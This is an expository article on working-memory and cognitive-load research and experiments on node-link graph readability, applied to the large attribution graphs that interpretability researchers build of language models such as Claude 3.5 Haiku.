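# Cognitive Load and Readability Limits in Large Causal Diagrams, with Application to Neural Circuit Graphs

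## Node-link diagrams, causal graphs and neural circuit graphs

A causal diagram shows what influences what. Engineers, cell biologists and epidemiologists use them, mostly as node-link diagrams, in which dots or boxes stand for things and lines stand for the relations between them. Small diagrams are easy to read. As a diagram grows, readers spend more effort keeping track of the lines, and past some size the diagram no longer helps much. Computer scientists who study graph drawing and psychologists who study cognitive load have both researched this limit. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on a person's limited capacity to hold information while thinking.

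The limit matters especially to researchers who study the inside of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They now draw causal diagrams, called neural circuit graphs, of how a model arrived at a single word. People have to read these graphs, which often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Graph vocabulary, and what a causal edge means

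In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a directed graph, every edge has a start and an end, and drawings usually mark the end with an arrowhead. A path is a chain of edges, each starting at the node where the previous one ended, and each edge in the path is called a hop. The graph Dallas → Texas → Austin has three nodes, two edges and one path of two hops. Adding an edge from Dallas to Austin would create a second path between those two nodes, with only one hop.

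Linear density is the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. With the extra edge, the Dallas graph has three edges and three nodes, so its linear density is 1. The maximum linear density rises with the size of the graph, because a directed graph of *n* nodes without cycles can have up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, or (*n* − 1)/2 per node. For 300 nodes, that is about 150.

An edge in a social network records a fact about two people, such as a friendship. It is often symmetric, and it implies nothing about how a change in one person would affect the other. An edge from A to B in a causal diagram is a stronger claim that B would change if someone changed A and held everything else fixed. A missing edge therefore means that A has no direct effect on B. Causal edges usually also have a sign and a strength, which show whether A raises or lowers B and by how much.

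To find the effect of A on C in a causal diagram, a reader needs every path from A to C, whereas one chain of acquaintances is enough to show that two people in a social network are connected. In the simplest, linear case, effects multiply along each path and add up across paths. Suppose that one unit of A adds 2 to B and one unit of B adds 3 to C, so the path through B has an effect of +6. If a direct edge from A to C has strength −5, the total effect is +1, and a reader who overlooked that edge would think it was +6.

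### How researchers build an attribution graph

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a score for each possible next token. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and process the information at each position with large collections of artificial neurons. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to label when they are used as the nodes of a causal graph.

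Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, worked around this by training a second network to imitate the MLPs. Their cross-layer transcoder has far more units than the original has neurons, but only a few of them are active at any moment. These units are the features, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept, such as a place or a word ending. The attribution graph then describes how the active features led to one output on one prompt. It has four types of node:

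- Features. Each active feature counts once per token position, so a feature that is active at three positions makes three nodes.
- Token embeddings, the numerical form in which the words of the prompt enter the model.
- Reconstruction errors, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to imitate. They feed into other nodes but have no incoming edges, and nobody can interpret them.
- Outputs, the candidate next tokens.

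An edge in this graph is a linear contribution. If the source node *s* has activity *a*(*s*), and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the weight of the connection to the target node *t*, the edge has the value

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*).

The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if that sum passes a threshold. For example, a source with activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target. The sums are exact because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activity, at the values they had on the prompt being studied. As a result, the edges describe only that prompt, and the graph leaves out why the model's attention went where it did.

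Other groups build their graphs from different units, but readers face much the same problem. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to using neurons as nodes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces and uses those as nodes.

### The Dallas example

A capable model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the same prompt with "Fact:" in front.

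Lindsey and colleagues drew features with similar roles as one box, called a supernode. The simplified diagram shows two routes that meet. Features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" excite a group labelled "say a capital", so named because it pushes the model towards naming one. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group then both excite "say Austin", which raises the score of the output "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses Texas operates alongside the two-step route.

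The team checked the diagram by intervening in the model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento", which pure memorisation does not easily explain.

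Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by several laboratories, describe the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with both the Texas step and the shortcut. They caution that such a graph is an execution trace that shows how a model handled one prompt, and that a general account of how the model stores facts would need many such graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, partly addressed this with 100 questions of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. A language model grouped the features of each graph and produced a group for the middle step in 97 cases. A manual check found the relevant features in two of the other three graphs.

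### How large the graphs are

The Dallas diagram fits on a page because people have simplified it heavily. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position; the averages for their largest transcoders were 88 in an 18-layer research model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the higher average, a ten-token prompt produces about 2,350 feature nodes, which could have up to about 2.8 million edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues put the number of edges in the millions even for short prompts.

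The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that influence the output least. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, so linear density (edges per node) falls roughly fiftyfold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider too much to interpret all at once. Some pruned graphs are smaller, such as one with 55 nodes that the default settings produced for a prompt calling for an acronym.

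Graphs reported in 2026 are in the same size range. The most detailed counts come from *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to the image-generation model FLUX.1[schnell]. Each of its 86 graphs traces the causes of a single feature, either in the part of the model that handles the image or the part that handles the text prompt. The table gives the medians for these graphs. The linear densities are approximate because they are the median number of edges divided by the median number of nodes.

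| Stage | Image feature: nodes | Edges | Linear density | Text feature: nodes | Edges | Linear density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging and pruning | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 139 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 | 318 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 | 303 | 1,010 | 421,750 | 418 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 53 | 493 | 61,240 | 124 |

Merging all the copies of a feature at different positions into one node makes the graph much smaller but also denser. Even after pruning, these graphs are very dense. A loop-free graph of 310 nodes can have at most about 48,000 edges, and the typical image graph has a third of that number. The typical graph for text features has about half of its possible edges.

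Node counts from different papers are hard to compare, though. Patel and colleagues worked with graphs of about 585 features at a pruning threshold of 0.7, and 40 to 80 at the stricter threshold of 0.4; their graph for the Dallas prompt had 42. The acronym example of Ameisen and colleagues had 27 nodes at a threshold of 0.7. The models, prompts and transcoders differed, and the threshold sets how much influence on the output to keep rather than how many nodes.

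### Readability, comprehension and faithfulness

A graph can succeed or fail in at least three ways, and success in one is only weak evidence of success in the others. Readability is how quickly and correctly people answer questions about the graph's structure, such as whether a path leads from one node to another. Comprehension is how well they can explain or predict the behaviour of the mechanism the graph represents. Faithfulness is how accurately the graph describes what the model does, which does not depend on the reader.

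A graph can be readable and still explain little. One test prompt in *Circuit Tracing* is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph's main edges run from the earlier "Sally" to the output and are easy to follow. But the graph doesn't show why the model attends to the earlier "Sally", because it leaves out the attention patterns. Wrong labels can also mislead readers. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds two numbers, they at first thought a feature represented "the sum ends in 5", when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". A reader could trace every edge of a graph with the wrong label correctly and still misunderstand the mechanism.

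A more readable graph can also be less faithful to the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features of the first layer. The resulting graph is far easier to follow, but it is less accurate if the original model does pass the information along step by step.

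Researchers test a graph's faithfulness by intervening on the model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. Using a similar test on their image model, Mazur and colleagues obtained averages of 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. These figures are respectable for a whole graph, but any single edge could still be misleading. Discrepancies grow with the number of layers between cause and effect, so claims about distant effects are less reliable.

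Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a decomposition is faithful only if the parts that matter on a given input still produce the right output no matter which combination of the other parts is removed. They train against removals chosen to break the model.

Comprehension has had much less attention. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they were judging a tool they had built. Patel and colleagues used a language model in place of a human reader to score the quality of supernodes. Arora and colleagues write that after someone has found and verified a circuit, much work remains before a human can make sense of it. Most measurements of how well people read large diagrams come from other fields.

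### What readers do with a graph

Those measurements depend heavily on the task, and readers of a neural circuit graph have at least four. The simplest is to find a node, for example to check whether the Dallas graph contains any feature for Texas. Good labels help most with this kind of search. A second task is to follow a path, for example by working backwards from "Austin" to see which words of the prompt it came from. A third is to grasp the overall structure. In the Dallas graph, two routes join and there is also a shortcut, which readers can't see by following any single path.

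The most demanding task is predicting what the model will do if someone suppresses a group of features. The reader must combine the signs and strengths of several paths, and the graph must be faithful to the model. Predicting the effect of a direct edge tests very little, because the usual experiment holds attention fixed, which almost guarantees the effect that the edge describes. Predictions become informative for effects two or more hops away.

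In the addition study, such predictions were only partly correct. For 36 + 59, the graph has one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. A reader would expect interfering with the last-digit route to change only the last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

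## Working memory, chunks and cognitive load

To predict the effect of suppressing some features, a reader has to combine several paths in working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. The best-known estimate of its size is "seven, plus or minus two". This limit does not imply that nobody can read a diagram with hundreds of nodes, although many people draw that conclusion from it and it may be true for some tasks.

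### Seven items, or about four

The number seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviews research on two different abilities. One is absolute judgment, which means identifying a single stimulus without another to compare it with. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and answered with the number assigned to it. They never confused two or three tones but often confused five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. The figure was about five for loudness, four for saltiness, and 10 to 15 for the position of a pointer on a line. Miller's average was about 6.5. This limit affects how many line widths or shades a diagram can usefully have, but not how many nodes.

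The other ability is immediate memory, which psychologists test by asking people to repeat a list. People could repeat about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits or five one-syllable words. A random word carries about three times as much information as a decimal digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people who can repeat seven decimal digits should manage only two or three words. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, the familiar units into which people group what they hear.

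Bigger chunks therefore let a person remember more. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised translating groups of binary digits into single numbers, so that 101 000 100 became 5 0 4, and eventually repeated about 40 binary digits without error. Volunteers who studied such a code for five or ten minutes improved less than Miller had expected from their memory for ordinary digits. He argued that the translation has to be almost automatic, or people lose the next group while they work on the last one. By the same reasoning, a box labelled "say a capital" saves effort only for a reader who already knows what such a group of features does. Experts in other kinds of diagram have learned many such chunks.

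Miller called it a fundamental mistake to treat the two limits as one process, and he suspected that the recurring sevens were a coincidence.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven is too high because people in ordinary memory tests rehearse the list and group its items. He defined a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. The letters *fbicbsibmirs* are twelve items to most people, but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. To count chunks, a researcher must therefore know what the chunks are or stop people from forming new ones. Some experiments do this by showing too many items too briefly to group, and others by having people repeat a single word aloud so that they can't rehearse. Across many such experiments, Cowan found a limit of three to five chunks,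 with an average of about four.

Psychologists still dispute whether these are fixed slots. Cowan listed seven opposing views, including that time, rather than the number of items, limits memory, that each kind of material has its own limit, and that every limit is specific to its task. In 2024, *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* by Morra, Patella and Muscella reported five experiments comparing Cowan's four-unit model with a rival seven-unit model. The question is hard to settle partly because researchers can't observe capacity directly. They calculate it from test scores using a model of how people attend to the display, and different models can give different numbers.

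How much people can remember also depends on the kind of material. Superbia‑Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, gave 181 people up to four sets of items to recall, usually of different types. People remembered more in total than the usual limit for a single set. A diagram also mixes words, positions and colours, so a reader may be able to keep more than four things in mind, though people in this experiment only had to recall the items, not reason with them.

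Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposed that working memory is limited in how well it holds the links between items and their places. His participants remembered lists of words and then had to recall one of them. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been on it. They still knew the words but had lost track of which went where. A graph reader with the same weakness would remember that the nodes "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital" were all in the diagram, but mix up which fed which.

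### How many variables people can relate at once

In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) proposed that the limit on how much people can remember is related to the limit on how well they can reason about it. In their account, memory is limited by the number of items a person can keep active, and reasoning by the number of relationships between those items.

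The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues call this second kind of demand relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together because the effect of each depends on the others. For example, "A mountain is larger than a molehill" relates two things. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things in a single decision, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Halford gave four as the usual adult limit in an earlier news item (University of Queensland, 1998), and said that overloaded people typically have all the knowledge they need but cannot integrate it in one decision.

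In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested the limit with statistical interactions. Suppose people prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. If that difference between flavours also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way. Each further variable adds another dependency and doubles the number of combinations.

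The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with such data. Each problem had a bar graph and an incomplete verbal description, and the participant chose the wording that made the description match the bars. Every variable had two values. To separate complexity from quantity, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars and a similar amount of text. They compared three-way and four-way problems in the same way.

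Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. Their confidence also fell. *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) quotes one participant as saying that "everything fell apart" on the four-way problems. In it, Halford warned that overloaded workers may oversimplify a task and so make the wrong decision. A person reading a neural circuit graph could do this by following only the thickest line.

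Participants could consult the graph, so forgetting the data can't explain the result. But this was a small group doing one rather artificial task, and the limit of four may not hold for every problem with four variables. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 220 students sets of statements such as "G > K" and asked them to put the letters in order without making notes. The average score was 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, a statistically significant but tiny difference. An ordering is much easier to build up step by step than a four-way interaction.

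*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people reduce relational complexity. Segmentation means dividing a task into parts and dealing with them one after another. Conceptual chunking means combining several variables into one, as when a driver reads a speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time. The drawback of chunking is that the dial does not show how the speed would change if the same distance took longer. Supernodes have the same drawback. Drawing all the Texas features as one box simplifies the Dallas graph, but a reader who wants to know what happens if only half of them are active has to expand the box.

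### Cognitive load theory

Relational complexity describes the problem, but a bad drawing can make an easy problem hard. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, covers both. Its starting point is that people learn less when a lesson demands more working memory than they have, and it distinguishes three kinds of load:

- Intrinsic load is what the material itself demands, given what the person already knows. In a causal graph, it rises with the number of causes that a reader must consider together.
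- Extraneous load comes from the way someone has presented the material. Following a line through a tangle of crossings is an example.
- Germane load is effort that helps people learn. A reader who compares several graphs to find a pattern they share is working harder now but may read the next graph more easily.

The distinction is useful for design, since it suggests removing crossings before removing causes. It is much harder to use in measurement, because a reader's rating of "very difficult" reflects all three loads together, as do the time taken and the number of errors. Researchers can keep the graph and the question the same, change only the layout, and attribute any difference in these measures to extraneous load. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining difficulty was unavoidable.

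Germane load is the most problematic of the three types. When students work harder, a researcher can call the extra effort germane if they learn more and extraneous if they learn nothing. Unless the researcher has an independent way to tell the two apart, the theory can accommodate either result.

### Measuring load when people read graphs

Huang, Eades and Hong (2009) avoided the problem by measuring total cognitive load. They asked people to rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale from "very very easy" to "very very difficult", and combined the ratings with accuracy and response time. They adapted the method from research on teaching materials. Apart from this study, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues knew of none before their own 2020 paper, *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, that had used cognitive load directly to evaluate network drawings.

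Effort, accuracy and time have different units, so the method first converts each to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average in the experiment. The efficiency of a drawing is then

*E* = (*z*(accuracy) − *z*(effort) − *z*(time)) / √3.

Suppose that readers of drawing A are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, effort and time. Its efficiency is (1 − 1 − 1)/√3, or about −0.58. Readers of drawing B have average accuracy, but their effort and time are each half a standard deviation below average, so its efficiency is about +0.58. B scores higher, but someone checking a model for a dangerous behaviour might well prefer A for its accuracy. The formula assumes, without empirical support, that the three measures matter equally.

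Huang and colleagues varied the drawing, the data and the task, using fairly small graphs, and found that all three affected cognitive load. They also proposed that performance changes in steps as load increases. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 152 experiments, calls this model compelling but not fully validated. The efficiency score cannot set a maximum graph size by itself, because it compares each drawing only with the others in the same experiment. Low effort is also ambiguous, because in the 2020 experiment physiological signs of load rose with difficulty and then fell, probably because people had given up.

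### From memory span to graph size

The popular argument against large graphs has two premises: people can hold only about four chunks in working memory, and reading a graph means holding its nodes there. If both are true, people can't read graphs with many more than four nodes unless they can group the nodes into chunks.

The first premise fairly summarizes Cowan's evidence if "about four" refers to his conditions, but those conditions exclude diagrams. Cowan left out tasks in which the items stay visible while people answer, because people can then reuse the same capacity. He also left out tasks in which people must store intermediate results as well as the items, because the results take up some of the capacity. For example, people find it hard to compare each item in a series with the one three places earlier, although this involves only three items. Someone reading a graph can look back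 at the page and also has results to remember, so four could be too low or too high.

The second premise is false because the page stores the nodes, and the reader looks at only a few of them at a time. The graphs in the experiments that Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues surveyed had a median of about 50 nodes, whereas the argument implies that almost no one could read a graph with 20 unfamiliar nodes. The survey also cites a study of other visual displays by Yost and North, in which a larger screen allowed 20 times as much data. People took three times as long, but their accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%. This shows that people can use far more data than they can memorise. It doesn't show that they can follow paths through a graph 20 times larger, because the tasks included searching and comparing, which are simpler than tracing connections.

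What the reader does have to hold is the state of the task. In the Dallas graph, suppose someone wants the total effect of the Dallas features on "say Austin" and has just reached Texas. That person must remember:

- the goal, which is the total effect and not just whether a path exists
- the current place, Texas, and the direction of travel
- the branch not yet visited, which is the shortcut that bypasses Texas
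- the intermediate result, which is the strength of the effect so far.

This is already about as much as Cowan's limit allows, in a diagram with only a handful of boxes. A larger graph doesn't necessarily add to the list. A chain of a thousand nodes, each with one outgoing edge, is tedious to follow but has no other branches to remember. In a dense graph, the branches accumulate quickly. If every node has three outgoing edges, a reader who follows one has two still to visit, and four after the next hop. The pruned image graphs of Mazur and colleagues are far denser than that, so a reader who tried to follow every branch would soon lose track.

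People can also reduce some of this burden by marking the edges they have checked or writing down a subtotal. These notes help them keep track of their progress, but help much less when the difficulty is in relating the variables, as Halford's participants found even with the bars in front of them.

### Inputs that add and inputs that interact

Consider a node with five inputs, each of which can be on or off. If their effects simply add, the reader needs only six numbers, the baseline and the effect of each input. With a baseline of zero, effects of +4, +3, +1, −1 and −2, and every input on, the running total goes 4, 7, 8, 7, 5. At each step the reader holds one subtotal and looks at one edge. Fifty inputs would take ten times as long, but the reader would still hold only one subtotal at a time.

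If the effects of the five on/off inputs depend on each other, the node may need a separate value for each of the 32 input combinations. For example, the first input might raise the node's activity when the second is off and lower it when the second is on, except when the third is also on. The first input's effect can differ across all 16 combinations of the other four, so a single number on its edge can't express it. A reader can look up one combination in a table, but explaining what the first input does requires relating all five inputs at once, which participants in the 2005 experiment could not do.

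Some interactions are easier than they look because a rule lets the reader work through them in steps. Suppose five switches control one lamp, and flipping any switch turns the lamp on if it was off, or off if it was on. The effect of each switch depends on the positions of all the others, so this is a five-way interaction. But anyone who knows the rule can go through the switches one by one and remember only whether the lamp is on. Interactions are harder when no rule divides the problem this way, and Halford, Baker and colleagues designed their problems to make such division difficult.

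The edges into a feature in an attribution graph resemble additive inputs, so a reader who wants to know why the feature was active on a given prompt can consider them one at a time, or start with the largest and stop when the rest are small.

Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder, because a feature is active only if its total input passes a threshold. The five inputs above total 5. If the threshold is 3 and an active feature's activity equals its total input, removing the +3 input leaves a total of 2, so the feature switches off and its activity falls by 5 rather than 3. The effect of the −2 input also depends on the +3 input. Removing the −2 input raises the activity from 5 to 7 if the +3 input is present, but from 0 to 4 if it is absent.

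A reader can still work out any one of these cases by adding up the remaining inputs and checking the threshold, which takes only one more step. The work grows when the feature feeds others, because each has its own threshold and the reader has to recalculate them in order. The graph also leaves out information the reader needs. It doesn't show how the intervention would change attention, or which features were just below their thresholds on the prompt and could switch on if something inhibiting them were suppressed.

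## How size and density affect readability

To find out how many nodes a readable graph may have, researchers have to show people graphs of increasing size and record when they stop answering correctly, because estimates of working memory cannot provide this limit. Yoghourdjian and colleagues did this in a 2020 experiment that asked people to find the shortest path between two nodes, a task that depends on individual connections.

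### The 2020 experiment

All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and nine often came across node-link diagrams and shortest-path problems. In each trial, they saw a graph with two nodes highlighted in orange and had to report how many nodes lay between them on the shortest path. The correct answer was always between one and six, but participants could also answer "unsure". They could not highlight a node's neighbours, and the experimenters asked them not to trace paths with the mouse.

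The graphs had 25 to 175 nodes, in steps of 25, at linear densities (edges per node) of 2, 4 and 6. There were two graphs for each combination, 42 in total. The team generated them with a version of the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges, so that a few nodes become hubs. A force-directed layout, which treats edges roughly as springs and makes nodes repel one another, placed the nodes on the page. The two highlighted nodes were on opposite sides of the drawing. The team based these ranges of size and density on pilot studies, in which people found the task too difficult at 175 nodes and the graphs unreadable above a linear density of 6.

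Participants did much worse than one might expect from the sizes of published network diagrams. The table shows where most answers stopped being correct. Each edge count is the number of nodes multiplied by the linear density.

| Linear density | Largest graphs before most answers failed | Smallest graphs with more than half the answers wrong or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 nodes, 150 edges | 100 nodes, 200 edges |
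| 4 | 50 nodes, 200 edges | 75 nodes, 300 edges |
| 6 | 25 nodes, 150 edges | 50 nodes, 300 edges |

At linear density 6 and 75 or more nodes, accuracy was about 16.67%, the score expected from picking among the six possible answers at random. The degrees of freedom in the team's statistical tests imply that about a third of all answers were "unsure", and nearly half at linear density 6. If the accuracy figure counts those as failures, people who gave a definite answer did somewhat better than chance.

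### Why there is no single cut-off

Readability in the table depends on both nodes and edges, so a limit on one alone, such as "no more than 100 nodes" or "no more than 200 edges", doesn't work. Among graphs with 200 edges, most answers were wrong or unsure when there were 100 nodes, but not when there were 50. Graphs with 50 nodes were manageable at linear densities 2 and 4 but not at 6.

The steps of 25 nodes also make the limits imprecise. At linear density 2, performance crossed the halfway mark somewhere between 75 and 100 nodes. At linear density 6, it did so between 25 and 50 nodes, a range over which the number of edges doubles. Yoghourdjian and colleagues describe the first limit both as "100 or more" nodes and as "more than 100".

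Each combination of size and density was tested with only 44 answers, from 22 people who each looked at two graphs. With so few answers, the difference between a 45% and a 55% success rate could easily be due to chance, and an unusually easy path in one of the two graphs could shift the result. A 50% success rate is also a very low standard, so the usable size for careful work is smaller than the table suggests.

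The number of nodes also correlated with people's own ratings of difficulty (0.71) and with errors (0.55). Response time correlated much more weakly with size (0.22), and not at all at linear density 6. People probably decided quickly that the task was too hard on these densest graphs and chose "unsure". Without those answers, larger graphs did take longer even at linear density 6.

### Effort rises, then falls

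The experiment also recorded pupil size, heart rate and electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Pupils tend to widen with mental effort. The EEG analysis looked at theta activity, oscillations of about four to eight cycles per second that usually strengthen as a task demands more of memory. The team combined accuracy, response time and rated difficulty into one hardness score for each graph, and expected the physiological measures to rise with it.

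The team found almost no correlation between task difficulty and pupil size (0.09) or heart rate variability (0.12), and none of the EEG correlations was statistically significant. When the team sorted the tasks into five groups from easiest to hardest, pupil size and most of the EEG measures rose at first and then fell. A straight line fits such a curve badly, which explains the weak correlations.

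Yoghourdjian and colleagues think that people stopped trying once the task became very difficult. Their analysis excluded "unsure" answers, so some participants had apparently given up but still entered a number. The short response times on dense graphs are consistent with this explanation. Screen brightness does not explain the fall in pupil size, because larger and denser drawings darken the screen slightly, which should widen the pupils. Heart rate variability did not follow the same curve, and the team suggests that stress kept affecting it after effort had dropped. The EEG evidence is the weakest, because the signal was noisy and covered only the last five seconds before each answer, in 20 of the 22 participants.

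The EEG also varied with how hard each participant had rated the graph. For easy graphs, activity was strongest towards the back of the head, which would fit judging the routes by eye. Hard graphs also involved frontal regions, though EEG can locate brain activity only roughly. The team took this as a sign of a step-by-step search, in which people remember the best path so far and compare it with the one they are following. A reader of the Dallas graph has to keep similar things in mind.

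### What predicted difficulty

Yoghourdjian and colleagues tested which properties of a graph best predicted its hardness score. Four properties each explained about 70% of the variation in hardness on their own: the number of edges, the number of nodes, the total number of edge crossings, and a measure of how sharply edges crossed across the whole drawing. Crossings on the shortest path explained only about half of the variation, and the path's length and straightness were poor predictors by themselves.

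Pairs of properties did better. The number of nodes and a combined measure of crossings together explained 84%, as did crossing angles and shortest path length. The number of edges and shortest path length explained 80%. A third property added too little to be worth including.

These figures do not show that nodes, edges and crossings each cause a separate part of the difficulty. A graph with more nodes at the same linear density has more edges, and more edges produce more crossings, so the four best predictors largely measure the same growth. The team had not designed the 42 graphs to vary these properties independently. They also had to leave linear density out of the models because it did not meet a statistical assumption, so its importance can't be judged from its absence from the list.

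An earlier experiment by Ware and colleagues had the opposite result. On sparse graphs of 42 nodes, the length and straightness of the shortest path were the best predictors of response time, and the total number of crossings was a poor one. But 93% of the answers were correct. Participants probably found the right path quickly, so its own features determined how long they took. On the harder graphs in the 2020 study, participants had to inspect many wrong paths first, so the clutter of the whole drawing mattered more. If so, a layout that makes a small circuit diagram easier to read may not help much with a large one.

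### How little evidence there is on large static graphs

The 2020 experiment is important because few others tested size directly. In their 2018 survey of 152 studies, Yoghourdjian and colleagues found a median of 49.5 nodes and 73 edges, and a median linear density of 1.5. Even a graph with 25 nodes at linear density 4, one of the easier cases in the 2020 experiment, has more edges than the survey's median. Of the surveyed studies, 28 gave no node count, and only 87 gave an edge count.

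Thirty-three studies used graphs with more than 200 nodes. In 23 of these, people could filter the graph or saw groups of nodes merged, so they never had to read the whole drawing at once. Participants also got easier questions about larger graphs. The largest graph had 113 million nodes, and participants only had to judge how similar such graphs looked. Almost all the graphs above 200 nodes were undirected or were trees, which have exactly one path between any two nodes, whereas neural circuit graphs are directed and aren't trees.

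Most researchers chose graph sizes without looking for a limit, favouring round numbers such as 20, 50 and 100. Yoghourdjian and colleagues report from their own experience that they often shrank graphs to keep sessions short. A few pilot studies are more informative. One settled on at most 50 nodes and 100 edges, another on 75 nodes and 150 edges, and a third found that people could handle at most 120 nodes at a linear density of 2.5 within two minutes. These results are informal and come from different tasks, but they are roughly similar to the limits reported in 2020.

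The survey also found that researchers seemed to stay within 200 nodes and 10% density when a task required detailed reading. It attributed this threshold to expert intuition and called for a controlled test. Density here is the share of all possible edges that are present, which differs from linear density. A graph at both limits would have about 3,980 edges, or nearly 20 per node. In the 2020 experiment, people were already failing with 100 nodes and 200 edges, a density of only 2%, so the older threshold is far too high for finding shortest paths in a static drawing.

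Density percentages are also a poor way to compare the readability of graphs of different sizes. At two edges per node, density is about 8% for a graph with 25 nodes and about 1% for one with 175, even though the larger graph is harder to read.

Later studies have had more participants, but not necessarily larger graphs. *On Time and Space* (2022) describes a comparison that had about 600 participants and used networks of about 50 nodes.

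### When an adjacency matrix works better

A graph can also be shown as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark in each cell where an edge exists. In the Dallas graph, the row for Dallas would have a mark in the column for Texas, and the row for Texas a mark in the column for Austin. Because the matrix has no lines, extra edges fill more cells but never cross or hide one another. Paths are harder to follow, though, because after finding Texas as a column, the reader has to find it again as a row before taking the next hop.

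Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, compared node-link diagrams with matrices on seven tasks. Participants estimated the numbers of nodes and edges, looked for the most connected node and for a node with a given name, and checked whether two nodes were joined by an edge, shared a neighbour or were connected by a path. The random graphs had 20, 50 or 100 nodes. Above 20 nodes, the matrix was better for most tasks, but the node-link diagram was better for finding paths.

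The graphs in Ghoniem and colleagues' study were unusually dense. Density, defined as √(edges / nodes²), was set at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. For 100 nodes, this gives 400, 1,600 and 3,600 edges, so even the sparsest 100-node graphs had a linear density of 4 edges per node. Matrices would probably have had less of an advantage on the sparse graphs that most other studies use.

Accounts of the 2004 paper's path-finding result differ. Its abstract reports a consistent advantage for node-link diagrams. But *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* (Bae and Watson, 2011) says this advantage disappeared at 100 nodes, and *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2017) says matrices did better on every task when the graphs were large and dense. Node-link diagrams may therefore not be the better choice for path-finding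 at every size.

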